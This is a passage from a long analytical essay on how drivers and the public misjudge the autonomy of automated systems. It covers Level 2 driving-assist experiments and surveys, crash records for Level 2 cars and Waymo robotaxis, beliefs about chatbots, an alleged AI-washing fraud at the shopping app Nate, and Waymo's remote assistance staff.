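The difference in confidence also showed in how people drove. AutonoDrive drivers had both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time in the recorded segments, compared with 77% for DriveAssist drivers. In the first segment, soon after they switched the system on, the figures were 81% and 61%. AutonoDrive drivers kept their feet away from the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54% for DriveAssist drivers. Super Cruise allows this, so it was not misuse, but drivers take longer to use the controls when their hands and feet are further from them. Both groups kept the system on for more than 90% of the drive.

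Near the halfway point, the car reached the edge of the area where Super Cruise works and returned control to the driver without advance notice, beeping and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. Of the AutonoDrive drivers, 23% needed more than five seconds to take hold of the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which paid for the study, lists this difference among the key findings in its fact sheet.

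The evidence for it is weak. Singer and Jenness had set four seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and the difference between the two groups at that limit was not significant (*p* = 0.22). They analysed the responses of 76 drivers, so 23% and 6% are about nine drivers and two. A researcher in the passenger seat told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest response times. Some drivers may also have been slow because they were waiting for the expert beside them to speak.

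The effect on beliefs is better established, and much of it persisted after the drive. The two groups' expectations still differed significantly in three of the eight collision scenarios and five of the 18 others. Asked which areas around the car the system could detect and respond to, 84% of DriveAssist drivers correctly excluded the sides, compared with 44% of AutonoDrive drivers. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a journal article on the same experiment, also reports that most but not all of the differences persisted.

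Where the gap narrowed, it was usually because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident, as they did in five of the eight collision scenarios. The AutonoDrive drivers' confidence in the collision scenarios did not change significantly. In the clearest case, the share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before driving to 62% afterwards. Half an hour of smooth motorway driving apparently persuaded these drivers that the system was better than their cautious booklet had said.

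An earlier experiment was more reassuring. As Singer and Jenness describe it, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people a correct description of adaptive cruise control, one that left out its problems, or one that added problems it did not have. The participants then drove in a simulator three times over six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and those whose description had left out the problems ended up trusting the system least.

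Singer and Jenness think the difference arose because their own drivers rarely met a situation that could prove them wrong. If so, drivers will keep believing exaggerated claims until they see the system fail, which can take a long time with a good Level 2 system. In a later study by Beggiato and others, 15 people drove the same route on real roads ten times with adaptive cruise control and tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered.

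The Westat experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the name, because the wording, pictures, tone of voice and researcher's behaviour changed along with it. It also had no group with neutral materials, so AutonoDrive may have raised expectations, DriveAssist may have lowered them, or both. This hardly matters to a company choosing between two brochures, but a regulator who wants to ban a word would need to know whether the word alone misleads people.

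One result suggests that recognizing a misleading name offers limited protection against its influence. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. Yet the AutonoDrive group as a whole still expected more of the system than the DriveAssist group did. This evidence is tentative because the drivers who found the name misleading may not have been the ones who overestimated the system.

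### Newer experiments with labels

Some labels seem to make very little difference. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, randomly assigned 478 people to read about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" in cars. They then read three short scenarios, about help with planning, parking and steering, that differed between the groups only in the label and related words.

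The label had no significant effect on 11 of the 13 outcomes, including how much people blamed the AI when things went wrong, how confident they would be driving with it and whether they intended to use it. People who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and rated it more benevolent, but with 13 outcomes, one of those two results could easily be due to chance. The experiment differs importantly from Teoh's because neither label suggests anything about who does the driving. A word like "Autopilot", which changes how people see the division of roles between driver and car, has more potential to mislead.

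Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested names that describe the division of roles. They showed 37 employees of Germany's federal road research institute videos of dashboard displays for seven systems, from Level 1 cruise control to remote driving. One group saw plain names, such as "Assisted Mode" for Level 2 and "Automated Mode" for Level 3, with short reminders of the driver's duties. The other group saw names styled like car marketing, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", with no reminders.

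The group given plain names and reminders answered correctly about the driver's role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the group given marketing names. The advantage looked largest for a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving. Six of the 19 people given plain names sorted all the system names correctly by automation level, while none of the 18 people given marketing names did.

The reminders probably accounted for much of the effect. More than half of the group that had them said they relied on them when answering. That group was also better at sorting the systems' icons, which were the same for everyone. Language may also have had an effect, because the plain names were in German and the marketing names were in English, as they often are in German advertising. Even with plain names, 13 of the 19 people could not put them in order, although everyone had read an explanation of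 the driver's role in each mode beforehand.

### Autonowashing and the channels beyond names

Liza Dixon, a researcher in human-machine interaction, named the wider problem in *Autonowashing* (2020). The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look more environmentally friendly than it is. Dixon defines autonowashing as making unverified or misleading claims that "misrepresent the appropriate level of human supervision required" by a partially automated product (quoted in O'Toole 2021). The definition also covers exaggerated claims about what fully autonomous systems can do reliably.

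The definition is useful because it focuses on supervision. A company can call its system brilliant without autonowashing, as long as it is clear that the driver must watch the road. By this test, much of the AutonoDrive booklet was ordinary salesmanship, but the term "self-driving" was autonowashing.

The definition is less clear about intent. Dixon describes autonowashing as a way to gain a competitive advantage and calls it a form of disinformation, which normally means deliberate deception. But she also counts people who unknowingly repeat a false claim. By that definition, a Tesla owner who tells a neighbour that the car drives itself is autonowashing, even though the owner has nothing to sell. It may be simpler to treat the company's claim and the owner's repetition of it as separate problems, since a rule on advertising could stop the first but would do little about the second. The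 term also covers only exaggeration, so a company that misled people by playing down its system's autonomy would not be autonowashing.

In TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), Dixon gives an example that involved advertising rather than a product name. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertised its new E-Class by asking whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself". Consumers complained that this was misleading and, according to TNW, the Federal Trade Commission became involved. Mercedes first contested the complaints, then withdrew the campaign.

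Drivers of the E-Class had to notice when it stopped steering, which was not easy. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) showed 80 volunteers videos of a 2017 E-Class dashboard, most of those without training struggled to recognise when lane centering was inactive. A buyer who had believed the advertisement would not easily have corrected that mistake while driving.

TNW reports that journalists and the public have picked up the carmakers' vocabulary, which spreads the confusion further. A reporter who writes that a car "on Autopilot" hit a lorry is using the correct product name, but may still leave readers thinking the car was driving itself.

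Executives' statements can also mislead because they are often about the future. Tesla aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027, which implies that the cars cannot do this yet, but someone who sees only the headline may miss the date. Some owners also advertise the cars, in effect, by posting videos of themselves asleep at the wheel. These videos have probably shown more people a car "driving itself" than a brochure would, and a company cannot withdraw them as Mercedes withdrew its campaign.

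None of the experiments above varied news coverage, executives' statements or owners' videos, so their effect on beliefs is plausible but unmeasured. Dixon's paper argues from case studies. Advertising also doesn't explain every mistake. Singer and Jenness recruited people with a notice that accurately described a car controlling its speed and holding its lane while the driver left the wheel and pedals alone. Even so, the researchers had the impression that many people arrived expecting something like Level 3 or higher. Volunteers for such a study may be unusually keen on the technology, but it seems that even a factual description of Level 2 can sound like self-driving.

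The evidence about car dealers is somewhat better. Singer and Jenness cite a study in which researchers interviewed salespeople for six car brands around Boston without identifying themselves, and many of the salespeople gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical systems. This could matter because, in the Westat experiment, drivers who had watched a researcher demonstrate the system kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had read the booklet and 49% for those who had watched the video. Drivers who had seen the demonstration were also the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds when the car handed back control, and on this measure the difference between types of training was significant (*p* = 0.043). The demonstrator followed an accurate script, which a salesperson may not do.

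## From belief to trust and supervision

Inflated expectations are dangerous mainly if they make people supervise the car less carefully. They may well do that, but watching a machine that rarely fails is also hard, and people might do it badly even when they know exactly what it cannot do. If mistaken beliefs are the main cause of poor supervision, drivers who understand their role should supervise well.

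### Regular users who treat the car as self-driving

Some of the most worrying figures come from people who regularly use Level 2 systems. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of around 600 owners, about 200 for each of three systems. The share who said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving was 53% among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Cadillac and Tesla about one time in 40, but it is very unlikely to produce the gap between either of them and Nissan.

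These answers do not necessarily reveal a false belief. An owner who is "comfortable treating" the car as self-driving may think that it drives itself, or may know that it doesn't and feel safe ignoring the rule. Some Super Cruise users may also have been thinking only of its hands-free design. Another IIHS question came closer to measuring belief. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe in ordinary driving became safe with the system on, and ProPILOT Assist users were the least likely.

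IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed to the differences, citing the systems' names and Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. But names alone cannot explain the order. In the 2018 telephone survey, the name "Super Cruise" inspired less confidence than "Autopilot", yet Super Cruise's regular users were the most comfortable in 2022. The commercials, the hands-free design and the kind of people who buy Cadillacs are all more plausible reasons. Most Super Cruise owners were men and most were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

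The Nissan figure also shows that a mistaken belief about hands-free driving need not make drivers comfortable treating the car as self-driving. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, Nissan owners were wrong about hands-free driving almost as often as Tesla owners, but here they were far less likely to be comfortable treating the car as self-driving. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough.

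About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not come back on. Both systems lock drivers out this way as a last step, after a series of warnings to pay attention. Some owners had confused a lockout with a brief suspension, such as the one that follows when a driver steers. Even so, many must have ignored repeated, explicit reminders that the car needed them, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of the driver's role. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, said many drivers had had to take over suddenly, sometimes while doing something "they were not supposed to". The vast majority of those who had received reminders called them helpful, which suggests they knew their attention slipped.

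### Knowledge and overclaiming

Chelsea DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, engineers at the University of Toronto, tried to measure how beliefs about a system relate to trust in it. *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* covers adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, which together make up a Level 2 system. Between April 2020 and January 2021 they surveyed 102 people in the United States and Canada who owned a car with at least one of these systems, and 262 who had never used either.

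Each person judged 51 statements about cruise control and 38 about lane keeping, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and rating their confidence from 1 to 7. DeGuzman and Donmez used signal detection theory, a method psychologists use for such judgements, to measure response bias separately from how well a person could tell real capabilities from imaginary ones. An ordinary quiz score would have combined the two.

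The method starts from two percentages. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of the system's true abilities to which a person says "it can". The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of false abilities to which the same person says "it can". A function called *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, which is knowledge in the useful sense, is then

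*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and response bias is

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

A *d′* of 0 means the person cannot tell true abilities from false ones. A negative *c* means a leaning towards "yes" and a positive *c* a leaning towards "no". Two invented drivers show the difference:

| | Says "it can" to true abilities (*H*) | Says "it can" to false abilities (*F*) | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
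|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 60% | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | −(1.28 + 0.25) / 2 = −0.77 |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05 | −(0.52 − 0.52) / 2 = 0 |

Anna and Ben know equally much about the car, but Anna overclaims, crediting it with most of the things it cannot do. A quiz score would hide or exaggerate this, depending on how many of the listed abilities were real. Ben would score 70% either way, but Anna would score 77.5% if three quarters were real and 52.5% if only a quarter were.

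DeGuzman and Donmez had confidence ratings, so they used a different measure of sensitivity, the area under the curve. This is the probability that a person leans more towards "yes" for a randomly chosen true ability than for a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score. They measured bias with *c*.

| | Cruise control, owners | Cruise control, non-owners | Lane keeping, owners | Lane keeping, non-owners |
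|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (area under the curve) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.27 | −0.05 |

Nobody did very well. Assuming the usual bell curves, an area of 0.62 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.4, less than half of what Anna and Ben have. An unbiased person with that *d′* would say "it can" to about 59% of the abilities a system has and 41% of those it lacks. Owners knew no more than non-owners, but they were significantly more inclined to say "yes" about both systems. Owning the car may have made them optimistic, or optimists may have been more likely to buy it.

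Both groups overestimated the systems more often than they underestimated them. They were wrong on 39% to 45% of the questions where a wrong answer meant overestimating the system, and on less than 25% of those where it meant underestimating it. More than a third of each group wrongly thought that lane keeping assistance would swerve to avoid something. Their average confidence in wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7, so they were not merely guessing.

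Non-owners who knew more tended to have lower trust, while those who leaned towards answering "yes" tended to have higher trust. Among owners, neither factor had a statistically significant relationship with trust. DeGuzman and Donmez conclude that these beliefs no longer significantly influence trust once people have experience with a system.

That conclusion is better supported for knowledge than for bias. The estimated effect of knowledge was clearly smaller among owners, but the estimated effect of bias was slightly larger. A shift of one unit towards "yes" went with 0.29 points more trust in cruise control among owners, on a five-point scale, and 0.23 points more among non-owners. For lane keeping, the figures were 0.27 and 0.21. The owners' estimates were not statistically significant because there were only 94 owners in one analysis and 62 in the other. Overclaiming may therefore affect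 owners' trust just as much as non-owners', and DeGuzman and Donmez call for a larger sample.

DeGuzman and Donmez also asked 150 of the non-owners and 43 of the owners how likely they would be to do other things while driving, from talking to passengers to texting. Non-owners who trusted the systems more said they would be more likely to do these things, but the effect was small. Each extra point of trust was associated with an increase of 0.14 points on a five-point likelihood scale, compared with 0.42 points for having both systems on rather than neither. Knowledge and bias predicted nothing further once the researchers accounted for trust.

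These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much overclaiming could matter. If Anna and Ben were non-owners, Anna's bias would be associated with about 0.17 points more trust than Ben's, and that extra trust with about 0.02 points more willingness to do other things at the wheel. Turning the systems on would increase that willingness by nearly 20 times as much. The true link between bias and willingness could be several times stronger, because noise in questionnaires shrinks such estimates and people may understate what they would really do, but it would still be weaker than the effect of having the systems on.

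### Knowing the limits and failing anyway

Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, and one does support a chain from belief through trust to supervision. DeGuzman and Donmez describe a simulator study in which Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) played down the limits of an automated driving system when training some people and stressed them when training others. The first group trusted the system more and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle appeared ahead. People with higher trust also looked more at a second screen and less at the road.

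Victor and colleagues (2018), as DeGuzman and Donmez describe their study, taught drivers the limits of a car with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, then had them use it on a test track. When a stationary inflatable car appeared ahead, 28% of the drivers saw it but did not take over in time to avoid hitting it. In interviews afterwards, many of them said they had trusted or expected their car to deal with it.

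These drivers were watching the road and had heard that the system had limits, but they did not apply this to the object in front of them, perhaps because the car had coped with everything up to that point. A mistaken belief therefore did contribute to the crash, but a questionnaire given straight after the training might have recorded the correct belief. Similarly, nearly everyone in the AutonoDrive experiment knew the driver's role, yet drivers who had seen the highly favorable materials kept their hands and feet further from the controls.

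Other evidence points to the supervising task itself. Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded people driving their usual routes and found them five times as likely to browse on their phones with both cruise control and lane keeping on as with both off. The systems may not have caused all of the difference, because people probably turn them on when the road is dull and they are most tempted to look at a phone. Drivers also get little practice at catching failures. In a 2016 survey of Autopilot users by Dikmen and Burns, 62% had experienced at least one unexpected or unusual behaviour, but only 14% had experienced two or more.

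In *Acceptance of Self-Driving Vehicles in the United States* (2026), Eric Stewart, a doctoral student at Colorado State University, tested whether people can catch errors when finding them is their only job. Stewart showed 62 people four videos of a car driving on ordinary roads, almost 16 minutes in total. A simulated system drew yellow boxes around traffic signs and displayed its identification of each one. Stewart planted seven errors, some missed signs and some misread ones, and told people to report any error they saw.

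On average, participants caught less than 15% of the errors. Half had read beforehand that the system was very reliable, and the other half that it was still in early development and might have bugs. The description did not significantly affect how many errors they caught or how much they trusted the system.

Stewart also varied the timing of the errors. People who saw them spread through the videos made an average of 23 reports, while people who saw five of the seven close together made 6.5. The first group was no better at finding the real errors, so nearly all of its extra reports were false alarms. In signal detection terms, spreading out the errors lowered people's threshold for reporting one without improving their sensitivity.

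The 15% figure should not be applied directly to drivers. The participants were not driving or in danger, and a misread sign in a video is easier to overlook than a lorry pulling out. After Stewart cleaned the data, 62 of the 213 participants remained. The two descriptions were also about the system's reliability, not its automation level, so they did not describe supervision as unnecessary. An error came about every two and a quarter minutes, far more often than a good Level 2 system fails, so Stewart did not really test the problem of rare failures. Participants supervised badly even though errors were frequent and they had nothing else to do.

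Mistaken beliefs therefore seem to be one cause of poor supervision, but probably not the main one. Training can improve supervision somewhat, but the lockouts and the test-track crashes show how far people's behaviour can fall short of what they were taught.

### Trust and the crash record

Poor supervision does not necessarily increase crashes, because the system may prevent some while the driver's inattention causes others. Whether trust is well calibrated depends on the net effect on crashes, which can be compared, at least roughly, with public trust.

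The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed American drivers every year from 2019 to 2025, asking how much they would trust each level of automation to prevent crashes. The share who strongly or somewhat trusted Level 2 rose significantly, while the shares for Levels 4 and 5 fell. Every concern about Level 2 in the surveys also became less common. In 2025, 47% of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, compared with 81% at Level 5.

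The foundation surveyed 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who first preferred a Level 4 car, 57% later chose a lower level, as did 57% of those who first preferred Level 5. Some of this shift would occur even if nobody had really changed their mind, because people may answer slightly differently each time, and anyone who first picked the top level can only move down.

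Trust in Level 2 systems has risen, but their crash record is less encouraging. IIHS (2024) summarises its studies with the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation that analyses insurance claims. Among 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. Among 2013–17 BMW and Mini cars, BMW's Level 2 system also brought no significant further reduction.

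HLDI could not tell from the claims whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on, so scrapes in car parks could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, dealt with part of this problem by using police reports from 17 states and counting only rear-end and lane-departure crashes. She compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had only automatic emergency braking (for rear-end crashes) or only lane departure prevention (for lane-departure crashes).

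| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with the safety feature alone | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes per mile | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane-departure crashes per mile | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The second column casts doubt on the apparent benefit of Level 2 in the first. ProPILOT Assist was meant for fast roads, and below 37 mph its lane centering worked only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the benefit should have been concentrated on motorways, but it was at least as large on roads where drivers would seldom have used the system. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Cicchino suspects that better headlights explain part of the difference, because the lane-departure gap was largest in the dark and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have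 good headlights. For BMW, she found 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than with the safety feature alone, but the plausible range was from 32% fewer to 17% more.

It is easy to be too optimistic about such data. HLDI had said in an earlier bulletin that early evidence showed ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes.

None of this shows that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. Cicchino did not know how often people used the systems, the numbers of crashes were small, and newer systems may do better. She also cites a study by Leslie and colleagues (2022) that found no meaningful difference in crash risk between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the system whose users were most comfortable treating their car as self-driving. One reason may be that people don't use it much, since nobody had ever turned it on in 28% of the cars that had it. Level 2 also has limited scope to help,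 since rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up only 6% of police-recorded crashes in the United States in 2021.

The evidence for robotaxis is much more favourable, though nearly all of it concerns one company, Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Because companies must report even trivial bumps to the federal government, the three IIHS researchers read the reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

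TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. According to Carrier Management (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

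The last figure partly reflects how robotaxis operate. *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that Waymo's cars had no passengers for nearly half of their miles, so there were fewer people to injure. Half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The data covered 2021 to 2024 and included no motorway driving.

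Waymo's own figures are more favourable still, showing 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*). Insurers are more cautious, and the trade association NAMIC wants credible claims data on how often crashes happen, what causes them and what repairs cost before insurers price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

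Trust is growing in Level 2 technology, which has no clear safety benefit, and shrinking in driverless cars, which do have one. This does not quite show that the public has things backwards, partly because the two sets of crash studies use different baselines. Cicchino asked what Level 2 adds to a car that already has the relevant safety feature, while Teoh and colleagues compared driverless cars with people driving all sorts of cars. A survey respondent who trusts "a vehicle with Level 2 technology" may be thinking of the whole car, including its emergency braking. That trust has a good basis, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues without any of these systems, even if the braking accounts for most of the reduction.

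A trend in trust also does not show whether people trust a system too much or too little. If drivers undertrusted Level 2 in 2019, the rise may have brought their trust closer to what the systems merited, particularly because the systems have changed since the cars in Cicchino's study were built. Level 5 cars do not exist, so nobody can check trust in them against a crash record. Teoh and colleagues published their results a year after the last survey, so the drivers surveyed could not have taken them into account.

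The evidence does support the narrower claim that trust in Level 4 fell during years when the largest body of independent evidence about it was favourable. Confusion about who does the driving is unlikely to explain this, because the AAA Foundation had explained the levels to its respondents first. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis was responsible, including reports of cars that drove past stopped school buses or through active police scenes. People who lost trust after such reports were not necessarily misinformed, because passing a stopped school bus is dangerous but enters the crash statistics only if the car hits something.

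## Beliefs about the autonomy of other AI systems

Researchers can check drivers' beliefs about a car's autonomy against SAE International's levels of driving automation. Chatbots, shopping apps and research software have no equally established scale, so it is harder to tell which beliefs about them are wrong. Still, evidence suggests that people both overestimate and underestimate the autonomy of these systems. In some products, hidden employees do work that customers credit to AI, while other systems do much more by themselves than many people think.

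### What people count as AI

People usually have to recognise a system as AI before they can judge how much it does by itself. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested this recognition in a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019). They randomly assigned each person one of four terms, "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten technologies used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Zhang and Dafoe did not define the terms, because they wanted to know what the words meant to people.

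Among respondents given the term "AI", 64% selected social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, 56% driverless cars and trucks, 55% smart speakers and 54% drones with no human controller. Fewer than half selected Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. Google Translate translates a page without human review, so many respondents overlooked some of the most thoroughly automated systems they used. Respondents given the term "automation" selected about one more item on average than those given "AI".

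Some of this apparent ignorance was inattention. Of the respondents asked about "robotics", 38% did not tick social robots and 32% did not tick industrial robots, though both items contained the word "robots". The Centre for the Governance of AI's appendix also shows that people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer items. The 63% for virtual assistants may therefore be close to the highest score possible on this question. Inattention does not explain why Google Search scored so much lower, since careless respondents should have missed every item about equally often.

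Another possible reason is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. Gustafson, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) suspected something similar in *How Americans View AI Tools*, after finding that only six in ten Americans counted chatbots, virtual assistants and talking humanoid robots as AI. But chatbots have since become commonplace, and people still think of them as AI. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, about three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind when they thought of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*).

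### How people think chatbots work

Most people misunderstand how chatbots answer questions. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, that offered four explanations. Only 28% chose the correct one, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The correct explanation was that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background wrote each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.

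All three wrong answers underestimate the machine, because they imply that people write the replies, either in advance or on the spot. The most popular one, that chatbots look up their answers, is also the most understandable. Many chatbots now search the web before answering, so someone who has seen one list its sources might well choose that answer.

People who mistake an AI system for a database underestimate it, but they can still trust it too much, since an exact answer from a database would need no checking. In interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, a study by the news and technology research centre CNTI, people often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and they largely took its answers to be accurate accounts of those pages.

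However, most people know that chatbots make mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025, 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. A Quinnipiac University poll (2025) found that only 22% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Many people may therefore check a chatbot's answers sensibly while misunderstanding how it produces them.

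Eom and colleagues also asked whether generative AI, which produces text and images, can act without instructions. The table combines the three levels of agreement into one category and the three levels of disagreement into another.

| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| can make the right decisions without human supervision | 22% | 25% | 53% |
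| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65% | 24% | 11% |

The 42% in the first row may be an underestimate of how many people usually think this way, because Eom and colleagues told all participants before asking any questions that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision", and gave self-driving cars as an example.

It is less clear how many of the 42% were wrong. Most chatbots in 2025 acted only when somebody typed a request, and in that sense they did only what people told them to do. But they also invented facts without being asked to, and most respondents knew this. The statement about decisions has a different problem, because it combines independence and competence. Someone who thinks AI decides alone but badly would disagree with it, and so would someone who thinks AI cannot decide anything.

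The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Since 42% and 65% add up to 107%, at least 7% of people must have agreed both that these systems can only do what humans tell them and that the systems should be held responsible for their decisions. Some of these people may have meant that the companies should be responsible.

### Hidden workers behind an app

A product can look more autonomous than it is because the customer sees only the result. If someone taps "buy" and a pair of shoes arrives, they can't tell from the screen whether software or a clerk filled in the order form. Companies can exploit this through AI washing, which means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI or its ability to run without people.

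The shopping app Nate is a well-documented example. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in April 2025 that it had charged Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. The app promised to let users buy from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, enter the billing details and confirm the order. Saniger allegedly told investors that it worked "without human intervention", except in a few unusual cases that the AI could not complete.

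According to the indictment, the app automated effectively none of its purchases, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made them by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and called the data a trade secret. Before the 2021 holiday season, he allegedly had engineers build simple bots to handle some orders, although he had told people that Nate did not use bots. He raised more than $40 million from investors. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

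If the allegations are true, customers overestimated the app's automation, but their mistake was less dangerous than that of a driver who trusts a car's automation too much and stops watching the road. Their orders arrived whether software or a clerk placed them, though strangers were presumably handling their addresses and payment details. The mistake mattered more to investors, because an app that needs a clerk for every purchase gets more expensive to run with each new customer.

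AI washing can also make people underestimate other products. Matthew Podolsky, the acting U.S. Attorney, said that this kind of deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs", and the public may react the same way. Someone who had read about Nate might reasonably suspect that a human was writing a chatbot's answers, which is what 6% of people told the Searchlight Institute.

### What remote staff do for robotaxis

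Robotaxi companies also employ people whom passengers never see, but these people do not do the machine's whole job. Their role became widely known in February 2026, when Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate committee that some of the company's remote assistants worked in the Philippines. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that the testimony spread widely online.

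Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor the cars. When a car is unsure about something, it sends them a specific question, and its software can use or reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped car.

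Waymo's figures make it implausible that someone in an office is steering each car. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, and the fleet drives over four million miles a week, an average of about 24,000 miles every hour. Even if the cars averaged 30 mph, which is fast for a city taxi, about 800 would be moving at once, or more than eleven for each assistant.

The staffing also limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours a week. That is about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, even if the staff are never idle. This could mean ten answers of ten seconds each on every ride or an 18-minute rescue on one ride in ten, which would give very different impressions of how much a car can do alone.

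Only the companies that operate automated vehicles know how often their staff intervene. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven of them for this number, and his office reports that all seven refused to give it. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about their vehicles' autonomy.

On SAE International's scale, a car that asks remote staff for advice and then drives itself is still Level 4, however often it asks, as long as it can reach a safe stop alone. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time. Tesla's staff, however, can take control remotely and drive a car at up to 10 mph, and during that time a person is doing the driving.

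Remote staff can affect a vehicle's safety without driving it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case.

People overestimate a robotaxi's autonomy if they think it gets no human help, and underestimate it if they take "remote assistance" to mean remote driving. It is unclear how many people make either mistake. Markey's office says the public was largely unaware of remote assistance before the office's investigation, but it cites no survey, and pollsters do not seem to have asked about it.

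### What agents do and what people think they can do

People may underestimate AI agents the most. These systems pursue a goal through many steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.
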